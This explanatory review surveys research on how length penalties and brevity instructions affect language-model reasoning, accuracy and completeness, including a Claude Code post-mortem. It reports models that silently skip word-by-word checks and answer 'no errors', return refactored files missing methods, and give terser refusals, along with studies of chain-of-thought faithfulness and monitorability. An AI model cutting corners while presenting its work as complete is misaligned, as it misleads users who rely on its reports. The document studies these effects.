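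Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, because their method, DEPO, shortened answers by similar proportions on easy and hard benchmarks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with DEPO, which includes a length penalty. The DEPO model's answers were 34% shorter on MATH500 and on both AIME sets.

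| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary training | 93.4% | 55.0% | 42.0% |
| 7B, DEPO | 94.4% | 52.7% | 39.2% |
| 1.5B, ordinary training | 86.8% | 33.5% | 27.3% |
| 1.5B, DEPO | 87.2% | 30.8% | 24.8% |

Accuracy fell in all four AIME results, each time by less than one problem's worth, while MATH500 accuracy rose slightly. This fits the prediction that the same cut in reasoning length lowers accuracy more on hard problems. DEPO also changes training in other ways, so the length penalty may not be the only cause.

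Limits on output length during testing can hide some of the accuracy lost when reasoning is shortened. Peng and colleagues stopped every test answer at 16,384 tokens, so some longer attempts at AIME problems were probably cut off. A model with shorter reasoning finishes more often, which can raise its score even if it reasons no better. A higher limit might help the longer-reasoning model more.

### How far reasoning can shrink

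Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, try to protect long solutions with a penalty that flattens out as answers get longer. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of length L earns

$$R=1+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}$$

With α = 4, going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the score by about 0.07 points, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. A correct answer scores more than 1 at any length, well above a wrong one.

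The team trained models on GSM8K alone and then tested them on harder problems too. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with average tokens in brackets:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| α = 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,056) |
| α = 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
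| α = 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

At α = 4, the model used 87% fewer tokens on GSM8K and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so most of its reasoning on these grade-school problems was evidently unnecessary. It wrote a separate chain of thought for only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, compared with 162 of the 500 MATH500 problems and all 30 AIME problems.

Accuracy dropped sharply when α rose from 8 to 10, and it fell by about twice as many points on the harder benchmarks as on GSM8K. Ling and colleagues say accuracy collapses once answers fall below a model's "capacity threshold". They use the phrase to explain failures of rival methods, which subtract a penalty from 1 and can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero. They didn't measure a threshold, and their results don't fit one set at a fixed number of tokens. On AIME, the α = 5 model scored 54.0% with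 an average of 8,458 tokens, which was higher than the α = 8 model's score with 9,618 tokens.

A developer who tests only on the training task could easily miss this kind of damage. With α = 30, the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on GSM8K, up from 76.5% before training. But its MATH500 score fell from 82.9% to 74.6%, and its AIME score from 27.7% to 21.7%.

The lenient treatment of long answers can't directly explain the good AIME result at α = 4, because Ling and colleagues limited training answers to 2,000 tokens, so the model was never rewarded for a 7,000-token solution. Its AIME score depended on how a habit learned on easy problems carried over to hard ones. Their other explanation, the large gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, is more plausible. In their tests, a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty scored 48.7% on AIME using 9,721 tokens,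 so its answers were longer and less accurate than those at α = 4.

### The questions most sensitive to length

Even a hard benchmark contains questions that a given model nearly always solves and others that it almost never solves. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore grouped questions by solve rate. The study sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K and MATH500 question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared each answer's length with the average length of the correct answers to the same question.

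- On partly solvable questions, with solve rates between 25% and 75%, accuracy was highest when answers were about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter. Much shorter and much longer answers were both less accurate.
- On easier questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dipped slightly for the longest answers.
- On harder questions, accuracy stayed low at every length.

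This is evidence that a model doesn't always gain more from extra reasoning as questions get harder. If a question is far beyond the model, more tokens may not help.

The grouping produces part of the pattern, though. Accuracy can't vary with length when all 64 answers to a question are correct, which was true of 72% to 94% of the questions in the easy groups. Accuracy also has little room to vary on the hardest questions, and the team left out any with fewer than three correct answers. The pattern also doesn't prove that shortening a long answer would improve it. An answer may be long because the model had already made a mistake and was having trouble correcting it.

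He and colleagues also trained models with rewards that pushed length in each direction. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two rewards were

$$R_{\text{short}}=y-\frac{L}{L_{\max}},\qquad R_{\text{long}}=y+\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where L_max is the maximum length allowed in training. The short reward reduced reasoning in every difficulty group. Accuracy improved on many questions that the original models had solved 25% to 50% of the time, and it changed little on the hardest and easiest questions. The long reward raised accuracy on some partly solvable questions and lowered it on others.

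The team compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the improvement under the short reward may have come from training on correct answers rather than from brevity. The long-reward runs are a partial control, since they also rewarded correct answers and had less consistent results. But the models in those runs filled much of the available space with text, which created other problems.

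Both rewards caused trouble as training continued:

| Reward | Model | What happened later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.7B | Length collapsed after about 35 steps, and the answers became much less accurate |
| Short | 4B | Correct answers kept shrinking, but wrong answers stayed long and fewer responses reached a final answer |
| Short | 8B | Length fell steadily, with a small late rise, and accuracy among completed answers stayed high |
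| Long | 1.7B and 8B | Length rose to near the limit, and only about 35% to 40% of responses reached a final answer |

The long reward evidently didn't improve reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed among the responses that reached an answer, and the added text contained more repetition, such as checking the same calculation again.

The failures under the short reward may be partly due to its design. It penalizes length in both wrong and correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* had found that this works worse than penalizing length only in correct answers. The penalty is also severe, since a correct answer that uses the full token limit earns 0, the same as an almost empty wrong answer.

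### Scaling the penalty by solve rate

One way to protect hard problems is to reduce the penalty when few of the model's attempts succeed. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, did this with a 15-billion-parameter model that they trained on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Their penalty applies only to the last 2,000 tokens before a 16,000-token limit:

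$$R=\text{task reward}-\lambda\,\frac{L-14{,}000}{2{,}000}\qquad\text{for }14{,}000<L\le16{,}000$$

Shorter answers have no penalty. For correct answers, λ is the fraction of the model's eight attempts that solve the problem. For wrong answers and any answer cut off at the limit, λ is 1.

Under the scaled penalty, a rare success on a hard problem keeps most of its reward. A correct 15,000-token answer would earn 0.50 under a fixed penalty with λ = 1. Under the scaled penalty, it earns 0.94 if it is the only correct attempt out of eight, and 0.56 if seven of the eight are correct.

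The team trained the same model with each penalty. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.3% (16,600) | 68.8% (10,500) | 76.4% (3,500) | 61.4% (14,900) |
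| Fixed penalty | 71.7% (11,100) | 68.9% (4,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 67.7% (7,000) |
| Scaled penalty | 78.3% (11,300) | 69.8% (5,800) | 77.3% (1,900) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The scaled penalty gave higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. On AIME, it gained 6.6 points for only 2% more tokens. To find where the gain came from, the team grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them:

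| Solve rate under the fixed penalty | Problems | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Accuracy, scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10% | 22% |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 75% or more | 19 | 96% | 94% |

The five problems of middle difficulty added about 5.4 points to the overall gain and the six hardest added about 2.4, while the easiest 19 subtracted about 1.3. This fits He and colleagues' finding that partly solvable questions are the most sensitive. But five problems is a very small sample, and the grouping favours the scaled penalty on harder problems. Some problems will have been placed in the harder groups because the fixed-penalty model was unlucky on them, and a second model would tend to do better on those anyway.

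On the six hardest problems, the scaled-penalty model's correct answers averaged 23,259 tokens, about 1,500 more than the fixed-penalty model's. He et al. had seen no such benefit on very hard questions, but they measured variation in the answers a model already gives. Pardinas et al. changed which answers training rewarded, which can teach a model to solve problems it previously failed.

Reasoning can also get shorter while keeping about the same number of steps. Pardinas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to divide the AIME reasoning into steps, and found about as many after training as before. In correct answers, each step was about 35% shorter. Steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% of the total to 14.2%. At least in this model, much of the reduction in length came from tighter wording and less repetition.

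He and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't assume hard problems need longer answers. Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), divides 16 attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Its reward for that question favors short answers if the shorter half is more accurate and long answers if the longer half is. If the halves tie, CARE rewards only correctness.

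The team compared CARE with ALP, another penalty scaled by solve rate, on MATH500 and three sets of competition problems. CARE's average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.5 points higher across the three Qwen3 models, and it used 7% to 17% fewer tokens. ALP still did no worse on average than training without a length term, so scaling by solve rate seems reasonable even if it isn't the best approach.

CARE's signal is noisy because one correct attempt can decide whether a question favours long or short answers. When the full group of 16 attempts favoured one direction, a random subset of eight favoured the same direction only about three-quarters of the time.

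### Scoring an overlong answer below a wrong one

Training usually gives 0 both to wrong answers and to answers that reach the token limit unfinished. Tan and colleagues instead give overlong answers −1, because about 10% of their model's outputs were excessively repetitive and abnormally long, and they wanted to discourage these more strongly than ordinary mistakes. Pardinas and colleagues also give −1 to an unfinished answer on a mathematics problem, and 0 to a wrong answer of under 14,000 tokens.

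A penalty for running out of tokens can reinforce wrong answers when the model can't solve a question. Suppose a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and an attempt that runs out of tokens gets −1. If four of eight attempts finish with wrong answers and the other four run out of tokens, the average reward is −0.5. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.5, so training makes the model more likely to finish on time with a wrong answer. This is most likely to happen on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and attempts are long.

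Tan and colleagues noticed the problem and corrected for it. After calculating the advantages, they set any positive advantage for a wrong answer to 0. They also raise any negative advantage for a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, so that a correct answer is never discouraged for being long. In their training runs, accuracy was lower without this correction.

The correction doesn't remove all the pressure to stop early. In the example, the wrong answers now have an advantage of 0, but the overlong ones still have one of −0.5. A model that was close to a solution when it ran out of tokens gets the same penalty as one that was repeating itself.

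The method reduced overlong outputs from about 110 in every 1,024 to one or two. Most of the overlong outputs were probably worth removing. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting length so aggressively may also have removed steps that hard problems needed, and they attribute the losses on AIME to this.

### When shorter answers are more accurate

There is also evidence that asking for brevity can improve accuracy considerably. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 questions covering mathematics, science, reading comprehension and common sense. On 115 of the questions, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better on average than large ones (70 billion or more).

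Hakim then gave those 115 questions to three small models and four large ones, with and without an instruction to limit answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. With the instruction, the large models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

On the GSM8K questions, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. On the MMLU science questions, they went from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 ahead. Hakim concludes that long answers hide large models' abilities because the added elaboration introduces mistakes.

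The explanation is plausible, and it fits He and colleagues' finding that overly long answers are less accurate on partly solvable questions. But the choice of questions makes the improvement look larger than it would be in general. Hakim tested brevity on questions that large models had done badly on with the standard prompt, so almost any change of prompt had more room to help than to harm. The test left out questions that large models already answered well, where a word limit could have caused new mistakes. The two reversals also rest on only 13 questions from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Hakim acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tended to overthink, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

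The tasks weren't well suited to detecting lost reasoning either. Only the 13 GSM8K questions required multi-step arithmetic, and 50 words is often enough to work through a grade-school problem. Brevity helped less where the questions needed more elaboration. On reading comprehension, which Hakim says requires combining information from several sentences, the large models fell slightly further behind. When Hakim asked for the final answer with no reasoning, accuracy declined for both groups of models.

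It is also doubtful that the result carries over to models with a separate chain of thought. The large models in the brevity test reasoned in the answer itself, so a word limit shortened both. In a reasoning model, a 50-word limit on the answer might leave thousands of tokens of reasoning untouched. The limit would then not reduce accuracy, but the test would not measure how shortening the reasoning affects it.

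Ling and colleagues asked reasoning models to be brief, using prompts such as "Please output as little as possible." The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.7% on GSM8K, from 92.4% to 91.4% on MATH500 and from 54.7% to 49.7% on AIME. Its GSM8K answers became 62% shorter, but its AIME answers became slightly longer on average, so shorter average length can't explain the loss on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on AIME, from 27.7% to 33.3%, but its answers also became slightly longer. In these tests, the instruction was least effective at shortening answers on the problems where the models wrote the most.

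## Skipped checks and incomplete code

A mathematics benchmark can't show whether a length penalty has made a model less thorough at other kinds of work, because it only measures whether final answers are right. Much of the effort in proofreading a page or reorganizing a program goes into text that needs no change, such as correctly spelled words and unchanged code. A model that has learned to save tokens can skip some of that effort, and the user may not notice.

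Early in 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects like these. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 math problems. They used the reward from Arora and Zanette, which penalizes length only in correct answers, and likewise left out the division by the standard deviation. The penalty applied to the chain of thought and the answer together. Their strongest runs cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length.

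To check that the model could still do mathematics, the researchers tested saved copies from the training runs on AIME 2025. Accuracy held up with and without the penalty. But each copy had only one attempt at each of the 30 problems, which gives a standard error of up to nine percentage points. The check rules out a collapse in accuracy, but it could easily miss a loss of two or three points like the one Tan and colleagues measured on AIME.

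### Proofreading by the paragraph

In the first of two detailed cases, the researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many errors it contained. Before training, the model recited the text and checked each word, and it was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong attempts, it considered the text a paragraph at a time, which took far fewer tokens, and concluded that there were no errors.

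In about 100 attempts per model, the trained model failed about 16 times, and about eight of those failures involved the paragraph method. That leaves about eight other failures, compared with six before training, so the shortcut accounts for nearly all of the drop.

The model chose the paragraph method at the start of its chain of thought. So besides trimming checks from the end of a solution, the penalty made the model more likely to begin with a plan that required less work, on a kind of task that never came up in training. When the researchers asked for step-by-step work, the model went back to checking each word, so it could still do the careful check but no longer did it as reliably by default. A user who receives the answer "no errors" can't tell which method the model used, and so has no particular reason to ask for the careful one.

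The evidence for the drop is moderate. The researchers estimate the difference at about 2.3 standard errors, but it comes from one text with one mistake. They also compared the penalized model with the original one, not with a model that had the same mathematics training and no penalty, so some of the change could come from the training itself.

Their training runs also suggest how a length penalty discourages rechecking. Reasoning models often write "wait" before going back over a step, so the researchers measured how often the word appeared per token. The rate fell during training with the penalty. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest had a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also rewarded less rechecking.

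The researchers report that Arora and Zanette had seen the average number of such reversals in a MATH500 answer fall from 19.14 to 6.39, although shorter answers naturally contain fewer of them. But on multiple-choice questions where the model had followed a planted hint, the number of reversals per token was about the same with and without the penalty.

### Stopping before the end of the file

The second case tested refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the tasks, which come from Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Each task supplies a file containing a class, which is a bundle of related functions called methods. The model has to move one method out of the class, turn it into a standalone function and update any code that calls it. The researchers asked the model to return the complete, working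 code.

Take an invoice program whose class has five methods, in this order:

1. `load`
2. `add_line`
3. `round_price`
4. `print_invoice`
5. `save`

The user wants `round_price` as a standalone function, and only `add_line` calls it. The model has to write the new function, change the call in `add_line`, and copy `load`, `print_invoice` and `save` unchanged.

The researchers compared three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at α = 0.6. Each version attempted each task 50 times. The compressed model's accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. It wrote the standalone function correctly and began copying the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been. In the invoice example, the result would contain `round_price`, `load` and `add_line`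 but not `print_invoice` or `save`.

Aider's scoring can catch this without running the program. It requires the new function to be about as large as the old method and the class to have shrunk by about the same amount. A class that has also lost `print_invoice` and `save` has shrunk too much, so it fails. Aider describes this scoring as a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test of whether the refactoring is correct.

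In both tasks, none of the methods after the extracted one needed an edit. The researchers therefore reordered the methods so that a later one called the extracted function and had to change, and performance recovered fully. The model seems to have stopped once no more edits were needed. If it had been stopping at a certain length, it would have dropped the later method again.

The researchers asked an LLM judge to predict from the chain of thought whether methods would be missing, and it couldn't. Catching this kind of omission therefore requires inspecting the file itself.

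### Harmless economy or a failed request?

The researchers are lenient because they think the model did the essential work and left out only code the user already had. This view has some merit, since programmers routinely exchange changes instead of whole files. Aider's preferred format, the unified diff, contains the lines to remove and add, with a little surrounding code, and a program applies these changes to the original. A diff would correctly leave out `print_invoice` and `save`, since reprinting them would only add length.

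The researchers had asked for the whole file. If a user or a coding agent saves the reply over the old version, they delete two working methods. Python can still load the shortened file, so the error may appear only when someone tries to print or save an invoice. The user can restore the missing code from an older copy, if one exists, but has to notice the problem first.

The omission is therefore a failure to do what the user asked, even though the model made every necessary edit. It does no harm if a programmer copies the new function by hand, but an automated tool that expects a complete file may break the program. A model could save nearly as many tokens by including a note that the remaining methods are unchanged. That reply would still be incomplete, but the user would know what to restore.

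The shortcut also relies on the model correctly judging which methods need an edit. It did so in the reordered versions of these two tasks, but the researchers had picked the tasks because accuracy on them had fallen so much. The results don't show how often the model would misjudge this in a larger program, where dependencies can be less obvious.

### Effects on other requests

The researchers found no such change in ordinary conversation. They compared the α = 0.4 model with one trained for the same number of steps without a penalty, using 100 single-turn prompts from WildBench, a collection of real requests to chatbots. An LLM judge checked only the final answers for confident falsehoods, confusion, inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information. The results for the two models were very similar.

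This is some reassurance that a penalty applied to mathematics doesn't damage everything else. But 100 prompts are too few to detect a small effect. If the number of answers with too little information had doubled from five to ten, the difference could easily have been chance. The test also compared general qualities, so it might have missed the kind of omission found in the spelling and refactoring cases.

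Larger experiments did find changes outside mathematics. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly about competition mathematics. They then asked the models to make other kinds of decisions, including predictions from medical records.

Before this training, Olmo3-7B-Think predicted diabetes for every patient with a glucose level in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. One method trained the model to match a token target given in the prompt. With a target of 1,000 tokens, it then predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half of samples for prediabetic patients, and a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk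 factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably than before.

The effect varied by task. After training with the same method, Qwen3-4B became more consistent at predicting the outcome of a bank's marketing calls. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave its most common answer 83% to 85% of the time, up from 74.7%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't make a model less reliable on every task, and results on one task don't reliably predict results on another.

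The two researchers also found that refusals with an explanation became less common under the penalty. They gave three models about 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception and used an LLM judge to sort the replies. With α = 0.4, terse refusals rose by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 3 for Nemotron-Nano-8B, compared with training without a penalty. The share of requests that the models complied with changed little, and not in a consistent direction. Someone with a legitimate purpose, such as writing a lesson on recognizing scams, would be less likely to learn why the model had refused.

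Models with more heavily shortened reasoning were more likely to admit relying on a planted hint when it changed their answer. The researchers who found this say Arora and Zanette had instead reported that length penalties make reasoning less faithful to what determined the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a different measure and found lower faithfulness in 11 of 15 settings, but another model reading the reasoning could usually still detect outside influences on the answer.

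The spelling and refactoring results come from two close readings of one small model's behaviour. They show that a length penalty can occur alongside shortcuts like these, but not how common the shortcuts are or whether they occur in much larger commercial models.

### Word limits in Claude Code

A case from April 2026 involved more capable models and a brevity instruction instead of a training penalty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem published that month, describes how one line in the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, contributed to worse code. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and it can affect every task.

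Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The company says this verbosity made the model better at hard problems but also used more output tokens. It tried to reduce the verbosity through training, product changes and the system prompt. A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls (the agent's requests to read files, run commands and so on) to 25 words. It also limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

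As worded, the exception covered only the final response. An agent that had just read a confusing error message could still use at most 25 words to explain it before its next action.

Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it alongside Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

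By then, complaints about Claude Code had been building for weeks, and the post-mortem traces them to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug kept removing reasoning on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive |
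| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose output | One evaluation fell by 3% |

The word limits can't explain complaints from March or early April. The change in reasoning effort is closer to the shortened reasoning that length penalties produce. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company considered that a good trade until users said they preferred the higher setting as the default. The bug, by contrast, deleted reasoning the model had already written, including the reasons for its earlier edits, so later steps went ahead without them.

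### What the post-mortem leaves unknown

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation on which scores fell or say what it measured. It also doesn't say how many evaluations were in the broader set, how much their scores normally vary, or whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If the set was large, one drop could be due to chance. Both models scored lower on the same evaluation, which makes chance less likely, but the post-mortem doesn't give enough detail to rule it out.

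What the models left out is also unknown. They may have skipped checks, written less complete code or stopped explaining their work. One plausible explanation is that the text between tool calls helps the model work as well as informing the user. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so writing out how a test result compares with the expected one can help it choose the next action. A strict word limit might remove that comparison. The 100-word limit could instead remove, for example, a note that part of the program was untested.

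The contribution of other prompt changes is just as unclear. Anthropic says that this line had an outsized effect, but also that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Both can be true, because removing one line shows only its effect within that prompt, and the line might be harmless in a different one. Anthropic doesn't give results for the other lines.

In Claude Code's source code at the start of April, the version for Anthropic's staff already contained the 25-word and 100-word limits, along with instructions to act as a collaborator. The version for outside users asked the model to be "extra concise" but gave no numbers. Staff may therefore have used the limits alongside different instructions from those customers had, which could be one reason internal use didn't expose a problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

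InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the result as a "3% quality drop", which is a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports, because Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one evaluation. It also reports a Reddit user's claim that the verbosity instructions remained after April 20. The user quotes "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", which are not the word limits that Anthropic says it removed, so the user may have found other brevity instructions.

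The same user wrote a script to counter five problems, including skipped rereading and a lack of written checks, and said that it improved the output. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the word limits had reduced quality. But the script addressed all five at once, and without a controlled comparison there is no way to tell which part helped, if any did.

A larger body of evidence comes from an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, which InfoQ also describes. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. One would expect this shift if the agent were skipping checks. But the audit covered real use, where several changes overlapped, so it can't separate the effect of the word limits from that of the other changes.

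The drop doesn't necessarily conflict with JetBrains' test of the Caveman plugin, which also shortened an agent's narration but caused no detectable loss of quality. With 82 usable pairs of runs, a 3% difference would be only two or three tasks, which is hard to detect. The plugin also set no fixed word limit for each message. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

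### The GPT-4 Turbo complaints

Before either case, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo complained in 2023 and 2024 that it was "lazy" because it wrote comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. Aider built 89 refactoring tasks to measure this. With Aider's existing editing format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and left such comments in four. Most of the original failures therefore had other causes, and much of the improvement must have come from fixing those. Prompts claiming that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000 lowered the scores. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that the problem was worse in the January 2024 preview, and Aider (2024) found that it was worse still in April's GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. In July, Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) reported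 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write more good code than fitted into a single response of about 4,000 tokens. Aider's tests showed that the requested format affected how often GPT-4 Turbo left code out, but nobody has shown that a length penalty caused the omissions.

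## Missing caveats and facts in written answers

Readers use caveats to judge when advice doesn't apply, how certain it is and what could go wrong. Caveats add length and matter only to some readers. Omitting one rarely makes a written answer wrong or changes its correctness grade, while a missing function can make a program fail a test.

Preference training handles this badly because the data record how many people preferred an answer but not how much each had at stake. Suppose 100 people ask about mould in grout, and three of them also plan to use an ammonia cleaner. If the other 97 slightly prefer the 13-word answer, it wins 97% of comparisons. A reward model that fits those votes will score the answer with the warning about 3.5 points lower, even though leaving the warning out could poison three people. Real raters are often more careful, since they can value a warning they don't need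 themselves, but a mild preference among many people can still outweigh a serious need among a few.

### Correcting a false premise

The extra words matter most when the question contains a mistake. Suppose someone asks, "Which vinegar works best mixed with bleach on grout?" An answer that accepts the premise, "White vinegar," needs only two words. A useful correction takes 13: "None. Mixing vinegar with bleach gives off toxic gas. Use diluted bleach alone." The word "None" would also be correct on its own, but the reader might think it means that all vinegars work equally well, and mix one with bleach anyway.

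*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a brevity instruction makes models more likely to repeat false information. It turned material from satirical websites and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish into serious-sounding questions. Some questions assumed something that never happened. The grading instructions give the example of asking for the name of the first canine president of the United States. A model passed these if it rejected the premise or said it knew of no such event. Other questions were reasonable, but the source had given a joke answer. A model passed these if it didn't repeat the joke as fact, even if its own answer was wrong.

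In 446 of the test's 876 items, the prompt included an instruction to be brief, such as "in a concise manner" or "in a few words". The other 430 had a neutral prompt. Of the 17 models, 11 did significantly worse with the instruction to be brief, by up to 20%.

| Significantly worse with a brevity instruction | No significant difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 (0324), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | DeepSeek V3 (original), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

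The six models in the right-hand column may still have got slightly worse, because a test of this size can miss a drop of a few points. The two groups of questions also differ in size, so the team can't have asked every question both ways. But if the brief group happened to contain harder questions, all 17 models should have tended to do worse.

Three LLM judges voted on each answer. The team checked 99 of the verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, so the judges were accurate enough to detect a fall of 20%. But the team balanced the sample between passes and fails, not between brief and neutral prompts, so the check doesn't show whether the judges made more mistakes on short answers.

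Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. That is plausible, but a model could have answered many of these questions correctly in a few words, such as "No dog has been president." The instruction may instead have implied that the user expected a name or a number, so the model supplied one. In that case, a higher word limit might help less than an explicit instruction to correct mistakes in the question.

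The team left out reasoning models, which could check a premise in the chain of thought and then reject it briefly. The result also comes from prompting rather than training. The WildBench comparison tested a model trained with a length penalty and found no clear change in ordinary chat answers.

### Answers that end properly but omit something

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, looked for omissions more directly by asking an LLM judge whether each answer missed part of the request. Their method, MinimalLM, shortens a model's answers without further training:

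1. An instruction tells the model to address every part of the request within about 200 words.
2. As the answer gets longer, the software raises the score of the stop token, which ends the answer.
3. A gate blocks this boost unless the text has reached an acceptable ending, such as the end of a sentence or a closed block of code.
4. If an answer reaches the limit of 1,024 tokens in mid-sentence, the software trims it back to the last complete sentence.

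The boosted score of the stop token is

$$\tilde z_{\text{stop}}=z_{\text{stop}}+b\,g\,w\,\ell\,(z_{\text{top}}-z_{\text{stop}})$$

where z_top is the score of the model's preferred next token. The gate b is 1 at an acceptable ending and 0 elsewhere, g depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token, and w is fixed at 1.1. The length factor ℓ rises from 0 to 1 between two lengths set for each model. Once g·w·ℓ reaches 1, the stop token catches up with the preferred token and the answer can end. With the team's settings, this happens only after about 380 tokens.

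The gate and the final trim are the guardrails. They check where an answer ends but not what it covers.

The team tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 330 questions, which gave 990 answers for each version of the method. In the table, an answer counts as incomplete if the judge thought it was cut off or missed something the user asked for.

| Version | Judge's score out of 10 | Incomplete | Cut off | Tokens saved |
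|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.42 | 14.7% | 5.7% | – |
| Boost only | 7.51 | 55.2% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Boost and guardrails, no instruction | 8.22 | 21.7% | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Instruction only | 8.07 | 22.0% | 0.6% | 45.3% |
| Full MinimalLM | 8.04 | 23.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% |

The guardrails prevented cut-off answers but not omissions. The judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers, compared with 12.6% of the original model's.

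The instruction alone left about as many answers incomplete as the guarded boost, but saved more than twice as many tokens. The boost can only end the original answer early, which removes whatever would have come last, while a model given the limit in advance can plan what to include.

Planning also explains why the judge rated MinimalLM's answers complete more often than truncated answers of the same length, even though MinimalLM's kept less of the original content. When the team cut the original answers to that length, they kept 58% of their content, but the judge rated only 11% of them complete, or 40% after trimming to the last full sentence. MinimalLM's answers kept 37% of the original content, and the judge rated 77% of them complete. An answer can therefore differ greatly from a longer one and still cover the request.

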